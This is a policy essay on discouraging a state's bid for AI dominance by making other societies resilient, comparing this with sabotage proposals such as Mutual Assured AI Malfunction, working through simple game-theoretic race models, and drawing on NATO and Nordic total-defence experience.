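# Denying the payoff of AI dominance through defensive resilience

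## Making an AI lead useless instead of stopping the project

A state that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) can sabotage the data centres where the rival trains its models, or threaten to retaliate with sanctions or missiles if the rival uses its AI against it. It can also make itself harder to harm by patching the software that runs its networks, giving hospitals a way to operate offline, and stocking enough medicine, fuel and spare parts that no one can coerce it by cutting off supplies. The rival might still build the most capable AI in the world, but it would have less to gain from doing so.

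These preparations are meant to discourage a bid for AI dominance by shrinking the reward. AI dominance is a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. For example, a government's AI might find flaws in foreign power grids faster than the operators can fix them, and the government could then dictate trade terms to those countries.

This is urgent in late 2026 because the United States and China are competing while AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the crucial role that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering as arguably the early stages of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in ever faster cycles. They also quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" AI was on the agenda again for his November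 meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, according to Liu and Widder (2026) in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, who question how real the race is. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, defences could still influence at least China's decision whether to race.

### Dominance and deterrence

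The strongest form of dominance is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state would have one if, for instance, it could destroy every rival's nuclear forces and shoot down any missiles that survived. AI dominance requires less, since a state can bully its neighbours without being able to rule the world.

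Whether AI could ever confer a decisive strategic advantage is uncertain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. They add that merely believing in such an advantage might tempt other states to attack preventively. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which leaves a state with a negligible chance of failing to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which also makes its losses negligible. This distinction is useful to defenders because a country that cannot stop the leader from prevailing may still be able to inflict heavy losses on it. A leader with a booming economy may then prefer to trade.

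Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it less attractive, as the United States tries to do with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That example comes from MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also explains the standard division of the subject:

- Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to achieve its aim. A country arms an ally, so that an invasion would probably fail.
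- Deterrence by punishment threatens costs in return, so that even a successful act leaves the attacker worse off. A country threatens economic sanctions if an invasion takes place.

Armed forces can deter by denial or by punishment. According to RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran*, the ability to reinforce quickly signals denial, while extra strike assets signal punishment. Deterrence theory owes much to Thomas Schelling. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* lists his conditions for success, which include clear communication, a credible threat and some assurance that a rival who complies will not suffer anyway.

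### Project denial and payoff denial

Understanding how a lead in AI would become power over other countries helps show where a defender might intervene. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to dominate all others. They expect AI to take over AI research, widening a small lead until nobody can catch up. The leader would then apply its AI to weapons and industry, developing new pathogens, cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation, drone swarms, missile defences and automated factories. Finally, it would use these capabilities or threaten to use them, perhaps to shut down every other AI programme for good.

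Project denial breaks this chain near the start by stopping or delaying the rival's AI project, for example through sabotage or by withholding chips. Payoff denial leaves the project alone and reduces what the rival could do to other states if it succeeded. Both are denial in the sense above. Payoff denial measures include patched software, rapid vaccine production and alternative suppliers. Defensive accelerationism (d/acc), Vitalik Buterin's programme of speeding up technologies that favour defence, promotes many of the same measures.

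Sabotage also requires the defender to know how far the rival has come and to choose a moment to act. Delaney points out that there is no definitive threshold at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and that a state could add computing capacity in steps too small to provoke a response. Payoff denial measures, such as preparing a hospital to work offline, do not depend on anyone spotting the right moment. They also do not require an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, which Rendall and colleagues find hard to imagine while the rival's activity still looks harmless.

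The leading state could also promise not to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest examine ways to make such a promise believable and find serious obstacles. Penalties that look heavy today may seem trivial to a state that has since gained enormous power, and its leaders or their intentions may change. Payoff denial is attractive because it does not depend on the leading state's good will.

Defensive resilience also has clear drawbacks. Defences take years to build, cover many separate systems, and must be in place before the rival's new capabilities arrive. Because the rival's project continues, so does the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A rival with no hostile plans could still cause such a disaster.

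### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for project denial is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025. In their view, no great power can let a rival acquire superintelligence alone, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They therefore expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, which should discourage anyone from racing ahead.

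The means escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemptively disrupting projects that look threatening. The threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out.

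On paper this is deterrence by denial, since the rival's project fails. MIRI argues that in practice it would slide into punishment, because sabotage would probably only delay a project:

- Developers track a model's performance closely during training. If someone corrupts the run, they can go back to an earlier saved version and lose only some of the work.
- Malware that destroys hardware has trouble reaching all of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely hit only 11% of those it could have affected. AI chips sit in many places, under different operators, who can simply cut the power once they notice something wrong.
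- Missiles and drones face a similar problem of coverage, and they are overt acts of force with a high risk of escalation.

MIRI also reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, but the result fits the technical argument.

A delay is a weak deterrent when the prize might be world dominance. To make a determined rival give up, the saboteur would have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on assets unrelated to AI or a general war. The threat would then be to hurt the country rather than to make its project fail. Better security at AI projects would also push saboteurs toward such threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack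 and other sabotage by using large numbers of AI systems to find and fix their own software flaws, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, a situation it describes as dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are far more exposed than this suggests. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. They also argue that delay is worthwhile. A rival that has to protect itself against sabotage spends money it would otherwise put into research, and one that carries on regardless reveals its intentions. They doubt that any state would carry on against such a response. But the response they have in mind includes escalation, so their scheme still includes punishment, though they argue that the less severe steps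 might be enough.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then resort to effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a one in four chance that such dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but separating them is useful. Payoff denial targets the first estimate, since a government confident that it could withstand a rival's AI would have less reason to resort to sabotage.

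### What resilience consists of

Resilience is the capacity to resist an attack, keep working during it and recover quickly. A rival's AI might break into the systems of a national power grid's operator and send commands to disconnect substations.

Resistance here means that the operator has patched its software and separated the control network from office computers, so the commands may never arrive. Continued operation means that if some do arrive and half the country loses power, staff can still isolate the healthy parts of the grid and switch equipment by hand, while hospitals run on their own generators. Recovery could take two days instead of two months if crews can restart power stations without an outside supply and have spare transformers to hand.

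How long a disruption would last may decide whether a government gives in to a threat. It can refuse a demand if it expects two days of disruption, but might have to give in if it expects two months without heating in winter. Resistance makes the attacker doubt that an attack would succeed, while continued operation and recovery reduce the leverage the attacker would gain from a successful one.

The word "resilience" often also covers defences of AI projects themselves, which serve a different purpose. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND that proposes resilience as an alternative to MAIM, lists infrastructure protection, preparation for degraded operation and disaster recovery alongside hiding, dispersing and hardening the country's AI facilities. Hardening a data centre protects an AI project from sabotage but does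 not keep a foreign AI out of the water supply. If the leading state hardens its data centres, its bid for dominance may also become harder to stop.

### Three acts that resilience might deter

A defender wants to discourage its rival from starting a bid for AI dominance, from using a lead for coercion, and from attacking outright. Coercion means using threatened or actual harm to make another state comply. Discouraging one of these acts does not by itself discourage the others.

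A rival can give up on attacking and still keep racing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose using resilience to deter AI-fuelled conflict, but they state that their strategy is not a way to win the race or restrict its pace. States also want advanced AI for economic growth and scientific discovery, and some may want it out of fear. MIRI notes that a government might see superintelligence as its only path to long-term security. Better defences in other countries do not remove that motive.

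Deterring an attack does not rule out coercion either. Hendrycks and Khoja note that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, and that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. It is hard to know whether this threat of punishment has prevented such an attack, but it is believable only for the gravest attacks. A rival could cause short, repeated failures at ports or in payment systems and offer to stop in exchange for a concession. Few would expect a nuclear response to a closed port, so the victim's ability to keep the port working matters much more than the threat of retaliation.

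Conversely, a country with spare transformers and full warehouses may be able to ignore blackmail over its grid, yet remain open to a surprise strike on its nuclear forces. Such an attacker does not need the country to comply, because it aims to remove the country's means of fighting back, which hospital generators do not protect.

A dangerous lead could emerge without a deliberate bid for dominance. In the United States, private companies are building the most capable systems, and Patell and Guest expect that the government might buy strategic capabilities from them or become more closely tied to them. A government that never sought dominance could thus gain the ability to dominate others, and its intentions might change once it had the opportunity. Other states would then need defences against the use of the lead, even if they had successfully discouraged deliberate bids.

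Those defences are still useful if every state races anyway, because a state that gains a lead must separately decide whether to use it. Delaney notes that a confrontation would draw resources away from the leader's own growth, reduce its trade and endanger its cities if any of the rival's nuclear weapons survived. Resilient targets give the leader another reason to hold back. Resilience also benefits a country whatever its rival does. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could allow countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI to pull ahead in the longer competition after it. He is concerned with accidents, misuse and disruption of all kinds, many of which a country would have to survive whether or not a rival had planned them.

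## How lower payoffs could change a rival's decision

A rival's motives for racing are growth at home, power over other countries and fear of someone else's lead, and resilience affects each one differently. A simple model illustrates this. Its numbers are arbitrary, so only the comparisons between cases matter.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that a state must choose once between racing and abstaining. It races if

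p(D + (1 − r)C) + q(1 − s)L > K

where

- p is its chance of winning the race
- D is what it would gain at home by winning, such as economic growth and better medicine
- C is what it could gain by coercing other countries if they had no defences
- r is the resilience of those other countries, from 0 (helpless) to 1 (impossible to coerce)
- q is the chance that another state will dominate it if it abstains
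- L is what it would lose in that case if it had no defences
- s is its own resilience, also from 0 to 1
- K is the cost of racing, including the money spent and any extra danger that the state brings on itself.

The first part of the left side is the expected prize. The winner keeps D whatever other countries do, but their resilience reduces what it can extract from them. The second part measures fear as the loss the state expects if it stays out. In the model, racing avoids this loss.

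Let p and q both be 0.5, with D = 40, C = 100, L = 80 and K = 60. If nobody has any resilience, the expected prize is 0.5 × (40 + 100) = 70, and fear adds 0.5 × 80 = 40. The total of 110 is far above the cost of 60, so the state races.

If the other countries raise their resilience to 0.8, coercion would bring the winner only 20 instead of 100, and the expected prize would fall to 30, half the cost of racing. But the state's fear still adds 40, and the total of 70 exceeds the cost of 60, so the state races. It would abstain only if its own resilience also rose, which would shrink the fear term to 8 and the total to 38.

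| Case | r | s | D | Prize | Fear | Total | Choice when K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resilience | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 110 | Races |
| Only the others are resilient | 0.8 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 70 | Races |
| Only the state itself is resilient | 0 | 0.8 | 40 | 70 | 8 | 78 | Races |
| Everyone is resilient | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 | 30 | 8 | 38 | Abstains |
| Everyone is resilient, large gains at home | 0.8 | 0.8 | 120 | 70 | 8 | 78 | Races |

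### Resilience has to be mutual

A country that hardens only itself can take away most of what a rival hoped to win by coercion and still fail to stop the race. In this example, even perfect resilience in the other countries (r = 1) would only lower the total to 60, which equals the cost of racing. Moderate resilience on both sides can achieve more, because if r and s are equal, the total drops below 60 once they pass about 0.56.

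Discouraging a rival can conflict with keeping leverage over it. The United States, for example, would have some interest in China being hard to coerce, because a China that feels safe has less reason to race. But the same Chinese defences would reduce American leverage over China. Defences can also create a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself alarm another.

Fear also falls if the state thinks others are less likely to win a dangerous lead. Suppose r is 0.8, the state has no defences of its own, and it lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3 after inspections of foreign data centres. The total is then 30 + 24 = 54, so the state abstains. Without the other countries' resilience, the same inspections would leave the total at 94. An agreement to hold back may therefore be easier to keep between countries that have little to gain from coercing each other.

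### Gains at home remain

Defences abroad don't change D, the gain at home. If D is 120, the expected gain at home is 60, which equals the cost of racing. Any remaining hope of coercing its rival or fear of being dominated would then lead the state to race, so it would be indifferent only if both sides had perfect defences.

These gains could be large. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* simulates 2025 to 2045 and estimates that an economy embracing AI agents would grow 3.8 percentage points faster each year than one that limited AI to tools. The estimate assumes that developers solve safety and control problems. It compares two ways of using AI within one economy, so it does not show how much of the growth depends on being first. A state that could get most of the growth by adopting foreign technology a year later would have a much smaller D. For a state that could not, discouraging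 the race would require a higher K, through project denial or penalties in an agreement.

### Only perceived resilience deters

The state making the decision has to act on an estimate of r. Suppose that both sides have resilience of 0.8 but the state believes that the other countries' is only 0.3. It then expects a total of 63 and races, even though the other countries' defences would thwart it. A country with poor defences could also deter a rival if it had a reputation for strong ones, at least until someone tested them.

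Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its real capabilities. In the model, p, q and L are also guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, and a government can overestimate both its prize and its danger.

### What the model leaves out

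The model treats the state as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Real governments revise their plans every few months as they watch each other, and an early sign of restraint may change what a rival does next. The model also holds p and q constant, although both depend on whether the other side races. A lone racer would probably win more than half the time. A state can also race, lose and be dominated, so q should strictly count only the extra danger that comes from abstaining.

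Private companies also fit this argument poorly. A firm that races for profit cares about its customers and competitors, and its share of C may be close to nothing. Resilience abroad would barely change its incentives, and might create customers for its security products. A government that wanted to stay out of the race would have to restrain such firms before its own choice had much effect.

Some leaders may also value being first for its own sake, as some did during the space race. A president who wants the prestige of building the most capable AI gets that prestige when the AI is announced, no matter how well other countries have protected their water supply. In the model, valuing being first would act like a larger D.

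### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Published models of the AI race differ mainly in when a state would prefer to hold back. Many start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. The models usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can take over most or all human intellectual work.

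Root (2026) applies this game to the United States and China in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising arms that might follow from an AGI breakthrough), repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes cumulative dangers such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not pursue its makers' goals.

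In this model, resilience would matter mainly by limiting the damage that wonder weapons could do. A breakthrough would then be worth less to the side that made it and be less threatening to the other. Forces and networks that could survive a first strike would also make preemption less attractive. But the original contest over growth would remain, as would the temptation to sabotage the rival's AI project.

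*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact condition for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives A, and the other receives a positive payoff B from adopting the technology afterwards. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

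Suppose that the other country stays at the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also incurs c. If the gain exceeds the cost, it accelerates. Now suppose that the other country accelerates. Both will bear c whatever happens, so it no longer affects the choice, and accelerating is better whenever A is larger than B. The result depends on one comparison:

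- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c, it is a coordination game. Both countries can stably stay at the baseline, which they prefer, but they can also get stuck in mutual acceleration.

Resilience would narrow the gap between A and B, because the winner could extort less and the loser would keep more of its wealth and freedom. For instance, if x = 0.25, A = 100, B = 20 and c = 15, accelerating against a cautious rival is worth 20 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If better defences change A to 90 and B to 40, accelerating is worth only 12.5, which is less than the cost c, and mutual restraint becomes stable. But if both countries were already accelerating, neither would have a reason to stop unilaterally, because A would still be larger than B. They would also need a way to slow down together and check each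 other's compliance.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries invest over repeated rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. These returns matter more when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and countries can then sustain a cautious pace if it yields more than racing, partly by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. As AGI gets closer, the gap between first and second place matters more, so defences that arrive only shortly before AGI would miss the period when restraint was easier to arrange. Root, by contrast, finds that repetition increases instability, so it cannot be relied on to produce cooperation.

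### The race as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma than as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side in a trust dilemma prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and races only because it expects the other to race. It therefore wants to keep an agreement as long as it trusts its partner enough, whereas a state in a prisoner's dilemma would break any agreement it could.

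They start from the assumptions of people who favour a race. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it succeeds, gambling that the war would stay limited.
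- An AI that could defeat the world's armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. An advantage this large would probably also require very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop methods of control.
- The few people in charge of the system would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with a payoff of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will do the same. This is why they think inspections could work without being perfect.

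A state that holds back alone gets a payoff of 0, which resilience would raise. If that payoff rose to 0.5, the required chance that the other side also holds back would fall to about 6%. If it rose above 1, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other side did, so the state would not need to trust its rival.

However, successful defences would weaken the assumption that AI dominance brings a decisive military advantage, and with it some of the reasons not to race. A rival that felt secure would be less likely to bomb the leader's data centres, so the leader could race more safely. This would lower K in the simple model above. If K fell from 60 to 35, the state that abstained when everyone was resilient would race, because its total of 38 would now exceed K. I know of no estimate of this effect.

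*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*

 is the title of a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that locates the boundary between the two games. The boundary depends on how good winning would be, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while that likelihood is below 10%. Resilience that halved the value of winning would lower the boundary to about 5%, so a government would need less worry about its own AI to prefer mutual restraint. The harm from losing does not move the boundary at all, but it does affect how much trust a government needs before it holds back.

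*Against racing to AGI* also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone has a payoff of 4 and mutual restraint has a payoff of 3. Because a lead may be too small to give complete domination, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff from racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This result is fragile because a state still does better by racing if the other races, and loses nothing by racing if the other does not. Resilience could reduce the payoff from racing alone to slightly below 3, which would make restraint the better choice for a state whose rival also holds back.

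### Fear of coming second

Fear of a rival can lead a government to build superintelligence even if it regards its own project as dangerous. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading to Chinese dominance or a Chinese accident, either of which it considers as bad as losing control of its own system. A government that cares only about its survival would go ahead. If American defences could bring the 20% risk below 10%, the same reasoning would favour waiting.

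A state that acts on this fear tends to spread it to its rival. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state that races gives its rival reason to think it must race too, and may convince the rival that mutual restraint is impossible. As a result, a rival that was not racing could become the competitor the first state feared.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why the prospect of a shared disaster may not stop such a race. In his model, one state deploys AGI first and the other follows. If the system proves unsafe, both suffer equally, so neither can escape the disaster by waiting. The cost of the disaster therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead once the value of AGI exceeds

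I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that the system is safe and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower. The size of the disaster does not appear. Tan calls the resulting range of values, in which states deploy although they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region".

This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who argue that a large enough risk makes restraint stable, but they start from a different situation. Their countries can still avoid the danger if both choose caution, whereas Tan's states are already racing and each assumes that if it does not deploy, the other will.

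Resilience would enter Tan's model by raising S, the share of the benefits the follower keeps. If the follower keeps a quarter, the value at which leading becomes attractive is twice what it would be if the follower kept nothing. At 40% it is five times as high, and at half there is no reason to go first. Tan proposes to share the benefits by treaty. Defences could achieve part of this without the leader's consent by preventing the leader from taking what the follower already has. But they would not give the follower any of the leader's new wealth at home, so they would probably leave S well below half.

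Tan also describes governments that race because they trust their own safety measures more than their rival's. The worse they think a disaster would be, the more eager they are to win the race. Such a government fears its rival's accidents, so protection against foreign coercion would not reassure it. It would also need defences against an AI that its rival could not control.

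## What NATO and Nordic total defence show about resilience as a deterrent

Finland has prepared for decades to keep its society running under attack by a much larger neighbour. Sweden did the same during the Cold War and began again in 2015. NATO, the military alliance that both countries later joined, has had resilience requirements for its members since 2016. Their experience is the closest available test of whether well-prepared targets discourage an attacker. Nearly all of the evidence involves attacks by Russia, and most of these are hybrid, combining sabotage, cyberattacks, disinformation and economic pressure while stopping short of open war.

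### How total defence works in Finland and Sweden

Total defence is a national system in which civilians, firms and public bodies share the work of defence with the armed forces. Finland kept its system after the Cold War. It still conscripts men and can call up a wartime force of about 280,000 from a population of 5.6 million. Its civil defence shelters can hold about 4.8 million people, largely because the law requires developers to include a shelter in most large buildings. In peacetime, many of the shelters serve as car parks or sports halls.

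Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, funded largely by a levy on energy, keeps stocks of fuel, grain and medical supplies. Manufacturers and importers of certain medicines must also hold enough for three to ten months of normal use. Companies in food, energy, finance and other sectors plan for shortages with officials. A supermarket chain, for example, might work out how to supply its shops if card payments and its ordering system fail on the same day. Since 1961 Finland has also invited politicians, executives, editors and officials to national defence courses, so that people who would have to cooperate in a crisis have already met.

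Sweden ran down much of its total defence system after the Cold War and has had to rebuild it. Everyone living there between the ages of 16 and 70 has a duty to contribute. Some would serve in the armed forces and others in civilian roles such as the rescue services. A nurse or grid engineer might have to stay in the same job. The authorities can also require firms to take part in planning. In 2020 Sweden held its first national total defence exercise in more than thirty years.

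Swedish households receive a brochure that asks them to prepare to manage for a week without help. It also tells them to treat any report that Sweden has given up resistance as false. That second instruction is part of what Sweden calls psychological defence, and in 2022 the country set up a separate agency for it to detect and counter foreign disinformation. A government with ample supplies may still give in to a threat if its citizens panic or believe the war is already lost.

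### NATO's requirements and the money behind them

Article 3 of NATO's founding treaty obliges members to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". This was fairly simple during the Cold War, because governments owned many of the railways, ports and power grids and could transfer them to NATO control. Private companies now own much of this infrastructure. According to NATO's *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3*, civilian assets provide around 90% of transport for large military operations, and commercial companies provide over 70% of the satellite communications used for defence.

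After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO and the European Union began the first of what OSW's *The resilience of the European Union and NATO* (2025) counts as two rounds of work on resilience. In 2016 NATO's members agreed on seven baseline requirements:

1. The government can take decisions and communicate with citizens in a crisis.
2. Energy supplies continue, with back-up plans for disruption.
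3. The authorities can handle large, uncontrolled movements of people and keep them out of the way of troops.
4. Food and water supplies are safe from disruption and sabotage.
5. The health system can cope with mass casualties and has secure stocks of medical supplies.
6. Telecommunications and computer networks work under crisis conditions.
7. Transport works for both NATO forces and civilian services.

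NATO's resilience requirements serve soldiers as well as civilians. A tank brigade crossing Germany needs working railways and fuel depots, so an attacker who disables them could delay reinforcements without fighting. But the requirements leave much to each government. In 2016 NATO called civil preparedness "above all a national responsibility", and it can assess a member's preparations but cannot make them itself.

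National officials launched an update of NATO's resilience requirements in April 2026, at a meeting that for the first time included a joint session with military logistics directors (NATO, 2026). NATO first published the requirements document in September, although the seven headings were already public. NATO's *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026) links the work to hybrid attacks that "occur more frequently". Pringle's *Amid worldwide doomsday prepping, NATO publicly shared its resilience requirements* (2026) reports that governments should have a physically protected crisis centre, a database of civil and military emergency healthcare, and arrangements for supplying blood and medicines. They should also be able to keep food and water flowing through a "sustained" crisis, because an attacker could otherwise coerce them by waiting for stocks to run out.

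At their summit in The Hague, NATO members also promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes (NATO, 2025). The 1.5% covers infrastructure protection, network defence and civil preparedness, but also innovation and the defence industry. A country could therefore spend most of it on arms factories and do little for its hospitals.

NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 members will meet the 1.5% guideline this year, but that figure is weak evidence of preparedness. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* points out that the summit declaration did not define what counts, and warns that governments could relabel existing civilian programmes as security spending. Members first reported their resilience spending at the Ankara summit in July 2026, but the Global Public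 Policy Institute's *Strengthening Resilience Across NATO* (2026), published that month, still called for clear criteria. A rival trying to judge how long Belgium could manage without imported fuel would learn little from Belgium's percentage.

### How resilience could put off an attacker

Prior (2018), in *Resilience*, cites the 2017 US National Security Strategy's claim that resilient infrastructure makes adversaries doubt whether they can achieve their objectives. An attacker that expects little effect should give up or look for another target.

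Resilience deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about the defences and cares about the effect they prevent. Some attackers may have other aims. Saboteurs who cut an undersea cable, for example, may count the headlines as a success even if internet traffic switches to other cables within seconds. They may also want to see how quickly the navy responds.

It is also hard to deter low-cost attacks through resilience alone. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that closing a port is worth 100 to an attacker and that a cyberattack on it costs 5, including the risk of exposure. If the port can do 80% of its work by hand, the attacker still gains 20, four times the cost. Resilience alone would make the attack unprofitable only if the port kept more than 95% of its work going. Alternatively, the port could stay at 80% while its government threatened penalties that raised the attacker's expected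 cost above 20. Resilience makes this easier by reducing the penalties needed from more than 95 to more than 15.

An attacker deterred by well-protected ports may turn to railways, elections or quarrels over migration in the same country. In *Turning strategy into praxis*, Rusinaitė (2025) notes that hybrid attackers look for weaknesses in the gaps between ministries' responsibilities. She writes that stronger bank security can stop an attack on payment systems but will not prevent the wider campaign. A port operator can reasonably count it as a success when the attacker moves to the railway, but the government has to ask whether total harm has fallen.

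### Russia's hybrid attacks have continued

One argument against relying on resilience as a deterrent is that Russia keeps attacking countries that have worked hard on their defences. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a cyberattack in 2007 crippled Estonian banks, media and government services for weeks. Estonia quickly strengthened its networks and now hosts NATO's centre for cyber defence. The Baltic states, Poland and Finland have led Europe's response to hybrid threats, yet CEPA reports growing sabotage in recent years, including industrial fires, jamming of satellite navigation and damage to energy and communication cables in the Baltic Sea. CEPA concludes that protective measures limit the damage but do not deter Russia, and that Western governments should add sanctions, expulsions and cyber operations of their own.

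These events show that resilience has not stopped hybrid attacks, but they are weaker evidence for punishment. Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia and expelled hundreds of its diplomats after 2022, and the sabotage continued. CEPA argues that the West has been too hesitant and should punish Russia quickly and in a coordinated way. Perhaps it should, but the record so far does not show that this would work either.

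Nordic total defence is also unlikely to change Russia's strategic calculations in the near term. Over many years it might help deter hostile acts short of war, especially if the Baltic states adopt similar systems, but it would be a complement to armed forces that could stop an invasion. Finland and Sweden seem to have reached a similar conclusion about their own security. Both applied to join NATO within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although they had some of Europe's most developed traditions of civil preparedness.

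Rusinaitė worries that resilience on its own could invite attacks. She draws on seven tabletop exercises run by the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki, in which officials worked through imagined crises. She found that democracies tend to emphasise resilience because they want to avoid escalation. She thinks a large, aggressive adversary is likely to see this as weakness, because improving one's own systems does not show a willingness to push back.

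The exercises are better evidence about the defenders than about Russia. The participants were officials from the countries doing the deterring, so the exercises could reveal their habits and blind spots, but not how the Kremlin interprets preparations such as Finnish fuel depots. Rusinaitė's warning rests on a broader argument about adversaries who do not share democratic norms, and on cases such as Germany's purchases of Russian gas. Germany hoped that trade would restrain Russia, but Russia cut the supply to try to prevent sanctions. In that case, though, Russia had leverage because Germany lacked resilience. An alternative gas supply would have weakened the threat whether or not Russia saw it as a sign of timidity.

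Her findings about coordination are more solid. Security ministries are often too busy with crises to build resilience, and tend to favour punishment. Other ministries control many of the tools for building resilience but rarely think of their work as deterrence. For example, an education ministry that teaches pupils to recognise disinformation might never talk to the officials who decide how to respond to it.

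### Counting attacks that never happened

Successful deterrence is hard to observe because the absence of an attack can have several explanations. If no one attacks Finland's water supply next year, the reason might be Finnish preparations, NATO's forces, a Russian decision to concentrate on Ukraine, or the lack of any plan to attack.

Simple comparisons between countries can also mislead. Countries near Russia tend to prepare more because they are in greater danger, so the best-prepared countries may suffer the most attacks even if their preparations work. Portugal faces a lower threat of Russian sabotage than Estonia because it is farther from Russia, not because it is less prepared. Attackers also hide their involvement, so a warehouse fire they set may never be counted as sabotage.

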